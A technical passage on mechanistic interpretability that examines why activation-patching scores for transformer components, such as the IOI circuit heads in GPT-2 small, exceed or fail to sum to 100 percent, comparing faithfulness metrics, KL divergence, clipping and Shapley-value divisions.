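Wang and colleagues reported 87 percent for nearly the same set of heads. The two figures have different denominators, but the denominators should be close if the model is equally likely to predict Mary or John when given unrelated names. The method of ablation probably matters more. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) varied the method for the same circuit. Replacing activations with those from single corrupted prompts gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, and ablating at every token position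 gave lower scores than ablating only at the positions that the circuit specifies. Vaidvanathan and colleagues used single prompts and all positions, while Wang and colleagues used averages and specific positions.

The highest scores came from ablating edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges and token positions but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated the edges outside the circuit at the specified positions, the median score was well over 100 percent. They call this concerning because this version of the test best represents the original hypothesis. They interpret a score of 130 percent as evidence against a circuit, since the circuit should behave like the model, not outperform it. Seeing scores outside the range from 0 to 100 percent might have led Wang and colleagues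 to choose different edges.

### Is more than 100 percent good or bad?

Mueller and colleagues answer this question with two metrics, because researchers use faithfulness for two purposes. Some want the components that improve performance, and others want to reproduce everything the model does, including the parts that hurt. The benchmark measures the faithfulness of circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the model's edges to all of them, and then computes

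CPR = ∫ f dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f| dk

where k is the proportion of edges in the circuit. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher values are better without any upper limit. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. If a method's circuits scored 150 percent at every size, its CPR would be 1.5 and its CMD 0.5. At 50 percent, the CPR would be only 0.5 but the CMD would be the same.

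Published CPR values go far above 1. For the IOI task in Gemma-2 2B, one method reached 3.20. This method refines attribution patching by estimating each edge's importance from the slope of the output at several points between the two prompts. CPR is an average over circuit sizes, and the full model scores 1 by definition, so some of the smaller circuits must have scored more than 320 percent. Mueller and colleagues describe f as the proportion of the divergence that a circuit recovers, but a proportion can't exceed 1.

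The same method has a CMD of only 0.04 on the same task, which means that its circuits were on average within 4 percentage points of the full model. The two results use the same importance estimates but different circuits. For CPR, the benchmark keeps the edges with the highest scores, so it adds negative edges last. For CMD, it keeps the edges whose scores are largest in absolute value. The overshoot therefore comes from leaving out the edges that work against the answer.

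*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition that used both metrics. A combination of four scoring methods achieved the best CPR for IOI in GPT-2 small, 2.43, with a CMD of 0.03. One team found that an edge's estimated score can be positive on some samples of a task and negative on others, so whether the edge is classed as helpful or harmful depends partly on the sample. The team filtered out edges with unstable signs and mixed positive edges with those of large magnitude, which gave particularly good CMD scores.

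CMD seems the better metric for explaining the whole mechanism, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports it for circuits in Llama 3.1. But Edin and colleagues object that CMD can give a worse score to a method for correctly finding a negative component. Suppose six components contribute +1 each and one contributes −2, so the gap is 4. A method that ranks them correctly by magnitude adds the −2 first. As the circuit grows, its faithfulness rises from −50 percent to 100 percent in steps of 25, and its average distance from 100 percent is 75 points. A method that overlooks the negative component and adds it last gets 25, 50, 75, 100, 125, 150 and 100 percent, so its average distance is 32 points and it has the better CMD despite being less accurate. Yet this effect can't be large in every model, because the circuits in Gemma-2 that the benchmark selected by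 magnitude have a CMD of 0.04.

### KL divergence as a remedy

Conmy and colleagues (2023) proposed replacing the logit difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For the clean run's distribution P and another run's distribution Q, it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log(P(t)/Q(t))

with the sum running over all tokens t in the vocabulary. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so it penalizes a run that overshoots the clean output as well as one that falls short of it.

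Zhang and Nanda define the effect of a patch as the fall in this divergence, D(clean‖corrupted) − D(clean‖patched). Dividing by D(clean‖corrupted) gives a normalized score that can't exceed 100 percent, because the divergence can't fall below 0. The score can be negative, however, if a patch moves the output further from the clean output than the corrupted output was. Using KL divergence on the IOI task, Zhang and Nanda found both negative name movers.

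A score based on KL divergence is even less like a share. In the example with components A and B from the start of this section, we can treat the output as the logit difference of a model with only two possible answers.

| Component denoised | Logit difference | Score by logit difference | Score by KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 125% | 99% |
| B | −1 | −25% | −100% |
| Sum of scores | | 100% | −1% |

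The overshoot is gone, but the scores are no longer additive. A's score of 99 percent also no longer shows that A went too far. A patch that raised the logit difference to only 3.24 would also score 99 percent, though it would score 81 percent by logit difference.

Another drawback of KL divergence is that it covers the whole vocabulary, so it also measures effects that cancel in the logit difference, such as a boost to all names. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore note that it tracks a lot of variation a researcher may not care about. Zhang and Nanda consider it reasonable for finding circuits, but for this reason they prefer the logit difference.

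KL divergence also compares only outputs, so errors that cancel can leave it unchanged. In the example with four components of +2 and two of −2, the incomplete circuit with two positive components has exactly the clean logit difference. If the model has only two possible answers, this circuit's KL divergence from the clean run is 0, the same as the complete circuit's. With a full vocabulary, the omission raises the KL divergence only if the missing components also affect other tokens. KL divergence is useful for testing whether a circuit overshoots the model's output, but a perfect score doesn't show that the circuit contains the opposing components.

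### What clipping hides

A simpler way to avoid impossible percentages is to clip them, replacing every score above 100 percent with 100 and every negative score with 0. Component B scores −25 percent because the output would be a quarter larger without it. Clipping hides this effect by raising B's score to 0, and it lowers A's score from 125 to 100. The clipped scores still sum to 100 percent, so they look like shares of the computation, with A responsible for all of it and B for none.

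Clipping scores to the range from 0 to 100 percent would raise head 10.7 from −44 percent to 0, the same score as a head with no effect. It would also lower the IOI circuit from 129 percent to 100, so the circuit would seem to account for exactly the whole gap, and readers could not tell that the other heads change from helping to harming.

Clipping scores to between 0 and 100 percent before averaging them can also change the average. Scores of 150 and 50 percent on two prompt pairs average 100 percent, but clipping the first to 100 lowers the average to 75 percent. Scores of −50 and 50 percent average 0, and clipping the first to 0 raises the average to 25 percent.

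A metric can also hide negative effects, even if nobody clips the scores. Probabilities can't fall below 0, so a harmful component has little room to lower a probability that is already small. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average head's. When they corrupted prompts by swapping the names, the right name's probability averaged 0.03. No head could lower this by more than 0.03, and a negative head had to lower it by about 0.027 to be detected. Head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, so the test missed it. When they used three unrelated names instead, the probability was only 0.0005, and the test missed both negative name movers, though the logit difference could still reveal them.

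Mueller and colleagues do not clip faithfulness because, they explain, no one can predict the best and worst possible values for a real network, so bounding the metrics would lose information. Their public leaderboard passes each CPR or CMD value through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, before averaging across tasks and models, so that no single column dominates the average. Unlike clipping, this keeps the order of the scores, but the results still aren't proportions. A CPR of 1 becomes 0.73 and a CPR of 3.20 becomes 0.96.

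### Small gaps

The more the components cancel, the smaller the total gap and the larger the percentages. If A adds 5 and B subtracts 4.8 instead of 1, the gap is 0.2, and the scores are 2,500 and −2,400 percent. A still adds 5, but its score has grown from 125 to 2,500 percent.

Small gaps also distort averages over prompts. Suppose two prompt pairs have gaps of 4 and 0.2, and a patch has effects of 2 and 0.5. The separate scores are 50 and 250 percent, so their mean is 150 percent. Dividing the mean effect by the mean gap gives 1.25/2.1, or about 60 percent. This figure is lower because it weights each pair by its gap, which gives the first pair twenty times as much weight as the second.

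The mean of the ratios becomes more erratic as the smaller gap approaches 0. If the second pair's gap is 0.02, the mean of the ratios rises to 1,275 percent, while the ratio of the means rises only to 62 percent. If the gap is −0.2, meaning the corrupted prompt produces a slightly higher metric than the clean one, the second score is −250 percent and the mean of the ratios is −100 percent, even though the patch raised the metric on both pairs.

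Miller and colleagues compared the two averages for the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had divided the circuit's mean logit difference by the full model's. Averaging the percentages from individual prompts instead gave substantially higher results. A few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent, probably because GPT-2 small's logit for the right name was barely higher than its logit for the wrong one. For example, if the full model has a logit difference of 0.01 and the circuit has one of 3, the score is 30,000 percent.

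The ratio of the means avoids such extremes, but it can hide how unevenly a circuit performs. If two prompts both have gaps of 4 and a circuit recovers 8 on one and nothing on the other, both the ratio of the means and the mean of the ratios are 100 percent, although the circuit matches the model on neither prompt. In Miller and colleagues' tests, the middle half of the scores for the IOI circuit spanned up to 50 percentage points, even with the ablation method fixed. They suspect that such a circuit results partly from balancing very high scores against negative ones, and advise researchers to report the worst case as well as the average.

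## How far from additive are real models?

Nonlinear steps, shared paths and backup heads can all stop patching scores from adding up, but this matters in practice only if the errors are large. Some experienced users of the method expect them to be small.

### The case for near-additivity

Heimersheim and Nanda write that "most effects from patching are linear and additive in logit space". They base this on their experience and give no measurements. They expect it because they think a component can easily change the logit difference by a fixed amount, such as +1, but not by a fixed proportion, such as a factor of 1.5. For example, a component that always subtracts 1 from the logit of a repeated name raises the logit difference on an IOI prompt by 1 whatever the other components contribute, so patches elsewhere don't change its score.

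This argument applies to what a component writes directly to the output. It doesn't apply when patching one component changes another's output, as happens with backup heads. Heimersheim and Nanda cite the Hydra effect study's finding that backups replace about 70% of a removed component's contribution. Noising a component that adds 1 logit would then have an effect of only about 0.3 logits. They consider this enough to make the component visible in most cases, but the components' effects are far from additive.

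Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda described a related pattern, which they call the additive motif, in *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), a study of how language models recall facts. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in the country of", some attention heads read the subject and raise the logits of many things associated with the Colosseum. Other heads read the relation and raise the logits of many countries. If the first group adds 2 to the logits of "Italy" and "Rome" and the second adds 2 to those of "Italy" and "France", "Italy" ends up 2 logits ahead of both "Rome" and "France", although neither group alone would put it ahead of both.

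The additive motif describes direct contributions to the logits within one run. These add up almost by definition, because the residual stream is a sum and the final layer norm is the only nonlinear step between it and the logits. Activation patches also change what later components compute, so their total effects can be far from additive even if the last step is a sum.

Most pairs of components probably interact very little. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that interactions between heads outside the IOI circuit and the rest of the model cluster around a median of zero. When Gong and colleagues removed random sets of heads, the joint effect was about the sum of the effects of removing each head alone. So most of the 144 cells in a heatmap could be nearly additive while the few heads researchers care about are not.

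### Adding up the IOI circuit

Vaidvanathan and colleagues list both effects for each of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit. The table gives the sums by group, in logits and as a percentage of the total gap of 3.68. These sums are calculated from rounded averages.

| Heads | Noising effects | Share of gap | Denoising effects | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.20 | 5% | 4.48 | 122% |
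| 8 backup name movers | 0.45 | 12% | 1.07 | 29% |
| 2 negative name movers | −2.08 | −56% | −2.46 | −67% |
| 4 S-inhibition heads | 3.67 | 100% | 0.56 | 15% |
| 9 duplicate token, induction and previous token heads | 3.42 | 93% | −0.13 | −4% |
| All 26 | 5.66 | 154% | 3.51 | 95% |

The denoising total of 95 percent is close to 100 only because positive and negative effects partly cancel. The heads with positive effects add 6.52 logits, or 177 percent of the gap, and those with negative effects subtract 3.01, or 82 percent. The effects of the name movers alone exceed the whole gap, and the nine heads that detect the repeated name seem to do nothing. If a researcher had overlooked the two negative name movers, the other 24 heads would have added up to 162 percent.

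The gap is also an average over 1,000 prompt pairs. Its 95 percent margin of error of 0.15 implies a standard deviation of about 2.4 logits across pairs, so a sum that matches the average gap may not match the gap for individual pairs.

For noising, the joint effect of the 26 heads is 4.75 logits, and the sum of their single effects is 0.91 logits (19 percent) higher. Sampling error can't explain this gap. Even if all 26 single effects and the joint effect were off by their full 95 percent margins, each in whichever direction widened the gap, the errors would account for only 0.86 logits.

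An error of 19 percent might still pass for near-additivity, but much larger interactions cancel to produce it:

| Interactions | Sum in logits |
|---|---|
| S-inhibition heads with the nine earlier heads (36 pairs) | −3.49 |
| S-inhibition heads with negative name movers (8 pairs) | +2.62 |
| Each backup with the three name movers as a group | +1.06 |
| All remaining interactions among the 26 heads | −1.10 |
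| Total | −0.91 |

The first three sums come from the interactions that Vaidvanathan and colleagues report, and the fourth is the remainder. The absolute values of the interactions add up to at least 8 logits, more than twice the total gap.

Each head's interaction with the rest of the model, which is the difference between its noising and denoising effects, also partly cancels when summed across heads. For the 26 heads, the positive interactions total +7.25 logits and the negative ones total −5.10, leaving a net of +2.15.

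For smaller sets of components, the errors can be larger or in the opposite direction. The single effects sum to 1.28 times the joint effect for S-inhibition head 8.6 and induction head 5.5, but to 0.80 times the joint effect for MLP 1 and MLP 2 in the year-completion task. For the 11 name movers and backups that Gong and colleagues removed, the single effects sum to about half the joint effect.

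The IOI circuit may overstate the problem, because it is known for its backup and negative heads. But larger models do not seem to be more additive. On the IOI and year-completion tasks, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that noising and denoising agreed even less in larger models than in GPT-2 small, with rank correlations as low as 0.10. That comparison shows that heads interact with the rest of the model, but it doesn't measure how far the sum of their scores is from their joint effect.

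### Patching two layers together

In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) compared single and joint patches to find out where a model stores an instruction it has read. They used the 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, a family of open language models. They gave the model an instruction, such as "Given an adjective, state its antonym", followed by an adjective, and saved the residual stream at the instruction's final punctuation mark. They then replaced the whole instruction with one filler token and inserted the saved vector, which they call an instruction vector, at that position.

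They patched every layer alone and every pair of layers together. Their main metric was the reciprocal rank of the right answer, which is 1 if the answer is the model's top token and 1/2 if it is second. They conclude that instruction vectors are superadditive, meaning that patching two layers together has a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

Their clearest example is a task in which the model states whether an animal can fly. In the 1B model after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), patching layers 3 and 7 together raised the reciprocal rank by 0.05 on average. No single layer was among the ten best choices, the weakest of which scored 0.02, so the separate effects of layers 3 and 7 sum to at most about 0.04. This is surprising because both patches are at the same position, and the later one overwrites much of what the earlier one changed, which would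 normally make the joint effect smaller than the sum.

Reciprocal rank can turn additive logit effects into superadditive ones. Suppose nine tokens have logits 3 higher than the right answer's, and each of two patches raises the answer's logit by 2. Either patch alone leaves the answer in tenth place. Together they raise its logit by 4, which moves it to first place and raises its reciprocal rank from 0.1 to 1. If the nine tokens were only 1 logit ahead, either patch alone would move the answer to first place, and the same two effects would look redundant.

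Heimersheim and Nanda show such a jump in GPT-2 medium on the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". As they patch successive layers, the rank of the answer changes abruptly around layer 15, where the answer's logit overtakes those of the last competitors. Changes at other layers barely affect the rank.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues prefer reciprocal rank because a patch can raise the answer's logit by raising every logit. They also report the same pattern for the logit. A logit difference would have avoided both problems. In their tasks, the right answer for the same adjective is its antonym under one instruction and its comparative under another, so they could have subtracted one answer's logit from the other's.

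Their averages also include a clear case of the opposite pattern. In the 1B model trained by direct preference optimization (learning from pairs of better and worse answers), patching layer 0 on the antonym task raised the reciprocal rank by 0.10, and patching layer 3 raised it by 0.11. Patching both raised it by only 0.07, a third of the sum and less than patching either layer alone.

To test their claim, Bigoulaeva and colleagues recorded a 1 for each prompt where the joint effect was at least as large as the sum and a 0 otherwise, then ran a t-test. The p-values are close to zero, but the published t-statistics suggest that the test mistakenly compared the average of these zeros and ones with 50 instead of 0.5, the value expected by chance. If exactly half of 100 prompts satisfy the inequality, comparing the average with 50 gives t = −985, a value that appears repeatedly in the results.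 Because the average can't exceed 1, this test would give tiny p-values whatever the model did.

The t-statistics imply that, for layers 3 and 7 in the task about flying, the inequality held on 62 of 100 prompts after supervised fine-tuning and on 50 of 100 after direct preference optimization. These counts include ties, such as prompts on which no patch changed the rank. The study is therefore good evidence that the effects of two layers on reciprocal rank often aren't additive, but weak evidence that they are generally superadditive.

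### Models of single cells

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, looked for non-additivity in transformers that learn from the gene activity of individual cells. In these models, the tokens stand for genes instead of words. Kendiukhov took archived results from three tissues, subtracted the sum of the single-component effects from the total effect, and allowed for sampling error:

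R = total effect − sum of single effects

lower bound = max(0, |R| − 1.96 × standard error of R)

For example, if the total effect is 1, the single effects sum to 0.15, and the standard error is 0.05, then R is 0.85 and the lower bound is about 0.75.

The lower bound was positive in 10 of 16 comparisons between runs. If R were zero, we would expect only about one positive bound. The median bound was 0.725 of the total effect, though Kendiukhov does not say whether it includes the six comparisons with a bound of zero.

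Kendiukhov attributes all of R to non-additivity, but R is also large if the patched components don't account for the whole gap. If they accounted for a quarter of it and unpatched parts of the model for the rest, R would be 75 percent of the total effect even in a perfectly additive network. Patching the same components together would separate the two causes.

For noising in the IOI example, R is 3.68 − 5.66 = −1.98 logits, with a magnitude equal to 54 percent of the gap. Only −0.91 of this comes from interactions among the 26 heads. The other −1.07 arises because noising the 26 heads does more damage than noising all 144. For denoising, R is only 0.17 logits, or 5 percent of the gap, so a small R doesn't prove additivity either.

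The single-cell result therefore shows that single scores often fail to account for the total effect, but the share due to interactions is still unknown. Kendiukhov also calls for larger samples.

### Compiled programs

Transformers compiled with Tracr are much closer to additive. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested 129 programs from InterpBench, a collection for evaluating interpretability methods, and 30 showed an interaction. Even in those 30, the interaction was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output.

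Interactions appear in these models when an operation combines two quantities that both differ between the prompts. Suppose a program outputs 1 if a text contains more a's than b's, and 0 otherwise. The clean text has three a's and one b, and the corrupted text has one a and three b's. Denoising only the count of a's gives three of each, so the output stays 0. Denoising only the count of b's gives one of each, so the output is again 0. Denoising both changes the output to 1, so the whole effect comes from the interaction.

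Researchers test circuit-finding methods on compiled models because the program shows which components belong to the circuit. But if the components barely interact with the rest of the model, noising and denoising give nearly the same scores, so a method that uses only one of them misses little. Such a benchmark can't show how the method would handle a head like 9.9, whose two scores differ widely. Vaidvanathan and colleagues warn that compiled benchmarks probably don't reflect the interactions in real transformers.

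Even in the 99 programs with negligible interaction, the components' scores need not add up to 100 percent, because the measurement does not detect double counting along a chain of steps.

### When should scores be nearly additive?

The choice of prompts matters most for a component's interaction with the rest of the model. This interaction tends to be small when the clean and corrupted prompts are similar. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that the interactions of the IOI heads shrink sharply when the corrupted prompt only swaps the names, so the size of an interaction is not a fixed property of the circuit.

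Additivity across components also requires that they do not feed into one another. Heads in the same layer meet this condition because they all read the residual stream before any of them writes to it. Later layers can still combine their outputs nonlinearly, so additivity is more likely if each later operation reads only one of the quantities that the patches change. Components come closest to the simple sum that Heimersheim and Nanda describe when only the final layer norm follows them and the metric is the logit difference.

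Components that can replace each other break additivity even if the other conditions hold, and they can do so even when noising and denoising effects agree. Backup head 11.2 has a denoising effect of −0.361 and a noising effect of −0.359, so on average it hardly interacts with the rest of the model as a whole. But its noising effect changes to +0.237 once the three name movers are corrupted. In contrast, head 10.10 has an interaction of −0.368 logits with the rest of the model but only −0.015 with the name movers. Testing whether two particular sets of heads are additive therefore requires patching those sets together.

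## Can the effect be divided so that the parts do sum to 100 percent?

Several methods divide an effect into parts that always sum to 100 percent. Each needs a rule for how to count the interaction, and different rules give different percentages for the same network.

The earlier two-component example is enough to compare them:

output = x + 2y + xy

Here x and y go from 0 to 1 as components A and B change from corrupted to clean, and the total gap is 4. The denoising scores were 25 percent for A and 50 percent for B, and the noising scores were 50 percent for A and 75 percent for B.

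### Patching components one after another

In cumulative patching, the researcher keeps each patch in place while adding the next, and credits each component with the further change its patch causes. If denoising A raises the output from 0 to 1 and then denoising B raises it to 4, A gets 25 percent and B gets 75. If the researcher starts with B, the output goes from 0 to 2 to 4, and each component gets 50 percent.

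The parts sum to the joint effect because each step starts from the previous step's output. The whole interaction goes to whichever component the researcher patches last.

The order in which two real heads are corrupted can decide which one looks more important. In the noising measurements of Vaidvanathan and colleagues, corrupting S-inhibition head 8.6 first lowers the logit difference by 1.214, and corrupting induction head 5.5 lowers it by another 0.579, so head 8.6 gets 68 percent of the joint effect. In the opposite order, head 5.5 accounts for 1.082 and head 8.6 for the remaining 0.711, so head 5.5 gets 60 percent.

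Two components have only two orders, but the 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 4 × 10²⁶.

### Averaging over every order

A component's Shapley value is its average contribution over all orders in which the components can be patched. Lloyd Shapley proposed the value in the 1950s to divide the payoff of a cooperative game among its players. In patching, the players are components and the payoff is their joint effect. In the example, A adds 1 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1.5, or 37.5 percent of the gap. B adds 2 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 2.5, or 62.5 percent.

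Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give the general formula. For component i among n components, with E(S) for the effect of patching the set S together, it is

φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [E(S ∪ {i}) − E(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other components, including the empty set. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, and the second is what i adds to them.

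With two components, each comes first in half of the orders, where it adds its denoising effect, and last in the other half, where it adds what noising would remove. Its Shapley value is therefore the mean of its denoising and noising scores. If we treat head 9.9 and the rest of the model as the two components, the head's denoising score of 70 percent and noising score of 8 percent average to 39 percent. The rest of the model's scores are 92 and 30 percent, which average to 61 percent.

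This shortcut doesn't work for a whole heatmap, because with more than two components, a component can also come in the middle of an order. For example, each input of a three-input AND gate has a denoising score of 0 and a noising score of 100 percent. The two scores average 50 percent for each input, and these averages sum to 150 percent. The Shapley values are 33.3 percent each, because an input changes the output only when it comes last, which happens in a third of the orders.

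Shapley values also sum to the joint effect of the chosen components, which may be less than the total gap. In the linear model with a residual stream, h1 and h2 get 37.5 percent each. The other 25 percent goes directly from the input to the output, so no division between h1 and h2 can include it.

### Why the Shapley value splits an interaction equally

The Shapley value is the only division of the whole joint effect that satisfies three axioms:

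- Symmetry: two components that add the same amount to every set of the others get the same value.
- Dummy: a component that adds nothing to any set gets 0.
- Additivity: if a metric is the sum of two others, a component's value for it is the sum of its values for those two.

These axioms determine how to divide the effect in the example. Additivity lets us divide x, 2y and xy separately and add the results. B has no effect on x, so A gets all of it, and B likewise gets all of 2y. The two components are interchangeable in xy, so each gets half by symmetry.

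The same argument divides any interaction equally among its members. Three components that interact get a third each, and so on. Kendiukhov uses this to express how far a single-component score m(i) departs from the Shapley value:

m(i) − φ(i) = −Σ I(T)/|T| + ε

Here the sum runs over every set T of two or more components that includes i, I(T) is the interaction of that set, and ε is the measurement error. In the example, A's denoising effect is 1 and its Shapley value is 1.5, so the difference is −0.5, which is minus half the interaction. The expression also works for noising if one measures the interactions from the clean run. The interaction is then 4 − 2 − 3 = −1, and A's noising effect of 2 exceeds its Shapley value by 0.5.

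### The cost of Shapley values

An exact calculation requires measuring the effect of every subset of components, which is infeasible for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Researchers can instead estimate each head's contribution by patching the heads one after another in randomly sampled orders. Each order takes 144 patched runs, so 1,000 orders take 144,000 runs for each prompt pair. If a head's contribution varied between orders with a standard deviation of 1 logit, the standard error of its estimate would be about 0.03 logits. The estimates still sum exactly to the joint effect because the contributions within each order sum to it.

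Another way to save runs is to ignore interactions among three or more components. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) does this for TinyLlama, a language model with 22 layers of 32 heads each. It computes a Shapley value for each head from a pairwise approximation, using 500 school mathematics problems, and finds the most important heads in layers 8 to 16. The approximation makes the calculation feasible, but the values are no longer guaranteed to sum to the whole.

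Shapley values for attention heads sometimes divide the output of a separate model rather than that of the language model. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) trains a classifier on measurements from the heads and computes Shapley values for the classifier's prediction. A head with a high value helps the classifier predict the outcome, but the language model may not rely on that head to produce its answer.

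### Dividing the final residual stream

Direct logit attribution divides the logit difference of a single run according to what each component wrote to the residual stream. Let c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on be the initial encoding and the components' outputs, which add up to the final stream. If w is the direction in the stream that Heimersheim and Nanda identify with the logit difference, and s is the number by which layer norm divides the stream, then

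logit difference = (w·c₀ + w·c₁ + w·c₂ + …) / s

apart from a constant that is the same in every run. The terms sum exactly to the logit difference, provided s keeps its value from that run. This is a convention, since removing a component would change s.

One can split the total gap among components by subtracting each component's contribution in the corrupted run from its contribution in the clean run. The differences sum to the gap, but a component can have a nonzero difference even if its output is the same in both runs. Suppose a component contributes 3 before division by s in each run, and s is 1 in the clean run and 1.5 in the corrupted run. Its contributions are then 3 and 2, so it accounts for 1 logit of the gap.

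Direct logit attribution credits an interaction between earlier components to whichever component turns it into an output. If a neuron computes xy in the example and writes it to the residual stream, the neuron gets 25 percent, A gets 25 percent and B gets 50 percent. A and B get no credit for supplying the neuron's inputs.

It can therefore differ greatly from the effect of removing a component, as it did for the name movers that Gong and colleagues removed. It also leaves out an S-inhibition head's effect in directing the name movers to the right name.

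### Multiplying by the slope

To approximate denoising with attribution patching, a researcher runs the clean and corrupted prompts once each and then calculates all the slopes of the output in one backward pass through the corrupted run. The estimate for a component is

score = (clean activation − corrupted activation) × slope at the corrupted run

with a sum over all the numbers in the activation.

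These estimates are additive within a component. For example, an MLP layer's score is the sum of its neurons' scores, because the formula only multiplies and adds. But the components' scores need not sum to the total gap. In the example, the slopes at the corrupted run are 1 for A and 2 for B, so the scores are 25 and 50 percent, which leaves out the interaction. At the clean run, the slopes are 2 and 3, so the scores are 50 and 75 percent. Attribution patching matches ordinary patching exactly here because the output changes at a constant rate when only one component changes.

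Double counting along a chain also remains. If A feeds B and B feeds the output, the slope with respect to A includes the path through B, so both components can score 100 percent.

Integrated gradients use the average slope along a path from the corrupted run to the clean run, instead of the slope at one run. On a straight path, all the activations move from their corrupted to their clean values at the same rate. At a fraction t of the way along, x = y = t, so the slopes in the example are 1 + t for A and 2 + t for B. Their averages are 1.5 and 2.5, so the scores are 37.5 and 62.5 percent.

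The scores sum to 100 percent because they add up every small change in the output along the path. The path determines how the interaction is divided between A and B. A straight path gives the same split as the Shapley value here, but a path that moves A fully before B gives 25 and 75 percent, the same as cumulative patching in that order.

Even on a straight path, integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree, because the gradients depend on states between the two runs. Suppose the output is x + 2y + xy². All four patched and unpatched runs give the same outputs as before, so patching with only fully clean and fully corrupted activations cannot detect the change, and the Shapley values remain 37.5 and 62.5 percent. But the average slopes become 4/3 and 8/3, so the integrated gradients scores change to 33.3 and 66.7 percent.

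The guarantee holds only for activations that one can vary independently, such as the outputs of heads in the same layer. The scores of those activations sum to their joint effect. Circuit-finding methods that average slopes but score connections throughout the network can still count the same signal in several layers.

Averaging slopes can, in principle, reveal a backup that has no effect in the intact model. If the output is q + (1 − q)b, where q is the name movers and b is a backup, averaging the slopes along a straight path from 0 to 1 gives each of them half the effect. But Gong and colleagues found little benefit for the IOI circuit. A version of integrated gradients for circuits ranked a randomly chosen backup head above another head 58 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for attribution patching and 50 percent by chance.

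### Are Shapley values good explanations?

The main argument for Shapley values is that they satisfy certain axioms. One of these, additivity, is convenient in patching because a head's value for the logit difference equals its value for the "Mary" logit minus its value for the "John" logit. Shapley values also average over the orders in which components are patched, so they depend less on one particular state of the rest of the model than scores from noising or denoising alone.

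Kendiukhov recommends Shapley values as an alternative to single-component scores. In a test on synthetic gene data, estimated Shapley values had a rank correlation of 0.789 with the true ranking of interactions, versus 0.412 for single-component estimates. Kendiukhov cautions that the data generator used the framework's own theoretical assumptions, so the test only confirms that the framework is consistent with itself.

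Kumar and colleagues object to using Shapley values to measure how much each input feature matters to a prediction, partly because the values depend on what counts as a separate player. Suppose B in the example consists of two duplicates, and patching either one has the same effect as patching both. If a researcher always patches the duplicates together, A gets 37.5 percent. If the duplicates are separate players, A gets 41.7 percent and each duplicate gets 29.2 percent, although nothing in the network has changed. Patching whole layers instead of separate heads could shift the percentages in the same way.

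They also object to evaluating a model on combinations of features that never occur together, because the model learned nothing about such cases. Shapley values computed by patching have a similar problem, because they average over all subsets, and most subsets mix clean and corrupted activations in ways that no prompt would produce.

A further difficulty is that the equal split comes from the symmetry axiom and not from any measurement of cause and effect. Take the chain in which A copies the input, B copies A, and the output copies B. Three of the methods divide its effect as follows:

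| Method | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative patching in layer order | 100% | 0% |
| Shapley value | 50% | 50% |
| Direct logit attribution | 0% | 100% |

Every row sums to 100 percent. The rows differ only in whether the credit goes to the component that first carries the signal, to the one that delivers it, or to both. We already know everything about how the chain works, so no further experiment could show that one row is right.

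Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposal by Frye and colleagues (2019) to average only over orders that place causes before their effects, which would give the first row. They consider it a significant limitation that the answer then depends on how much one already knows about the causes. This objection is weaker for transformers, where the order of the layers is known, but heads in the same layer still require another rule.

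Averaging can also hide effects that change sign. If we treat the 26 heads of the IOI circuit as one player and the other 118 heads as another, the circuit gets 95 percent of the gap and the other heads get 5 percent. That 5 percent is the average of a noising score of 39 percent and a denoising score of −29 percent, so the small share does not mean that the other heads hardly matter.

Exact cancellation would give a component a value of 0 even though it affects the output. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that an input feature relevant to a prediction can likewise have a Shapley value of 0 while an irrelevant one has a nonzero value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables. A feature is relevant in this argument if it appears in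 at least one rule that explains the prediction and would stop doing so if any condition were dropped.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) attributes such results to the sets of features included in the average. Any group of players may form in a cooperative game, but the paper argues that some sets of features should not count in an explanation. These proofs show that satisfying the axioms doesn't guarantee agreement with other reasonable ideas of importance. They depend on a particular definition of relevance, so they don't directly show that Shapley values misrank components in a transformer. In *Shapley Residuals*, Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2020) sought to quantify the limits of the Shapley value for explanations.

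Values that sum to the right total can also predict other joint effects badly. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier tests in which researchers used Shapley-based scores to predict a model's output with different parts of its input masked. The predictions were worse than always guessing the average output.

### Reporting the interaction separately

The parts also sum to 100 percent if the interaction gets its own entry. In the example, A gets 25 percent, B gets 50 percent and the interaction gets 25 percent. This avoids dividing the interaction between A and B, but the entries still depend on the direction of the patch. If patching starts from the clean run instead, they are 50, 75 and −25 percent.

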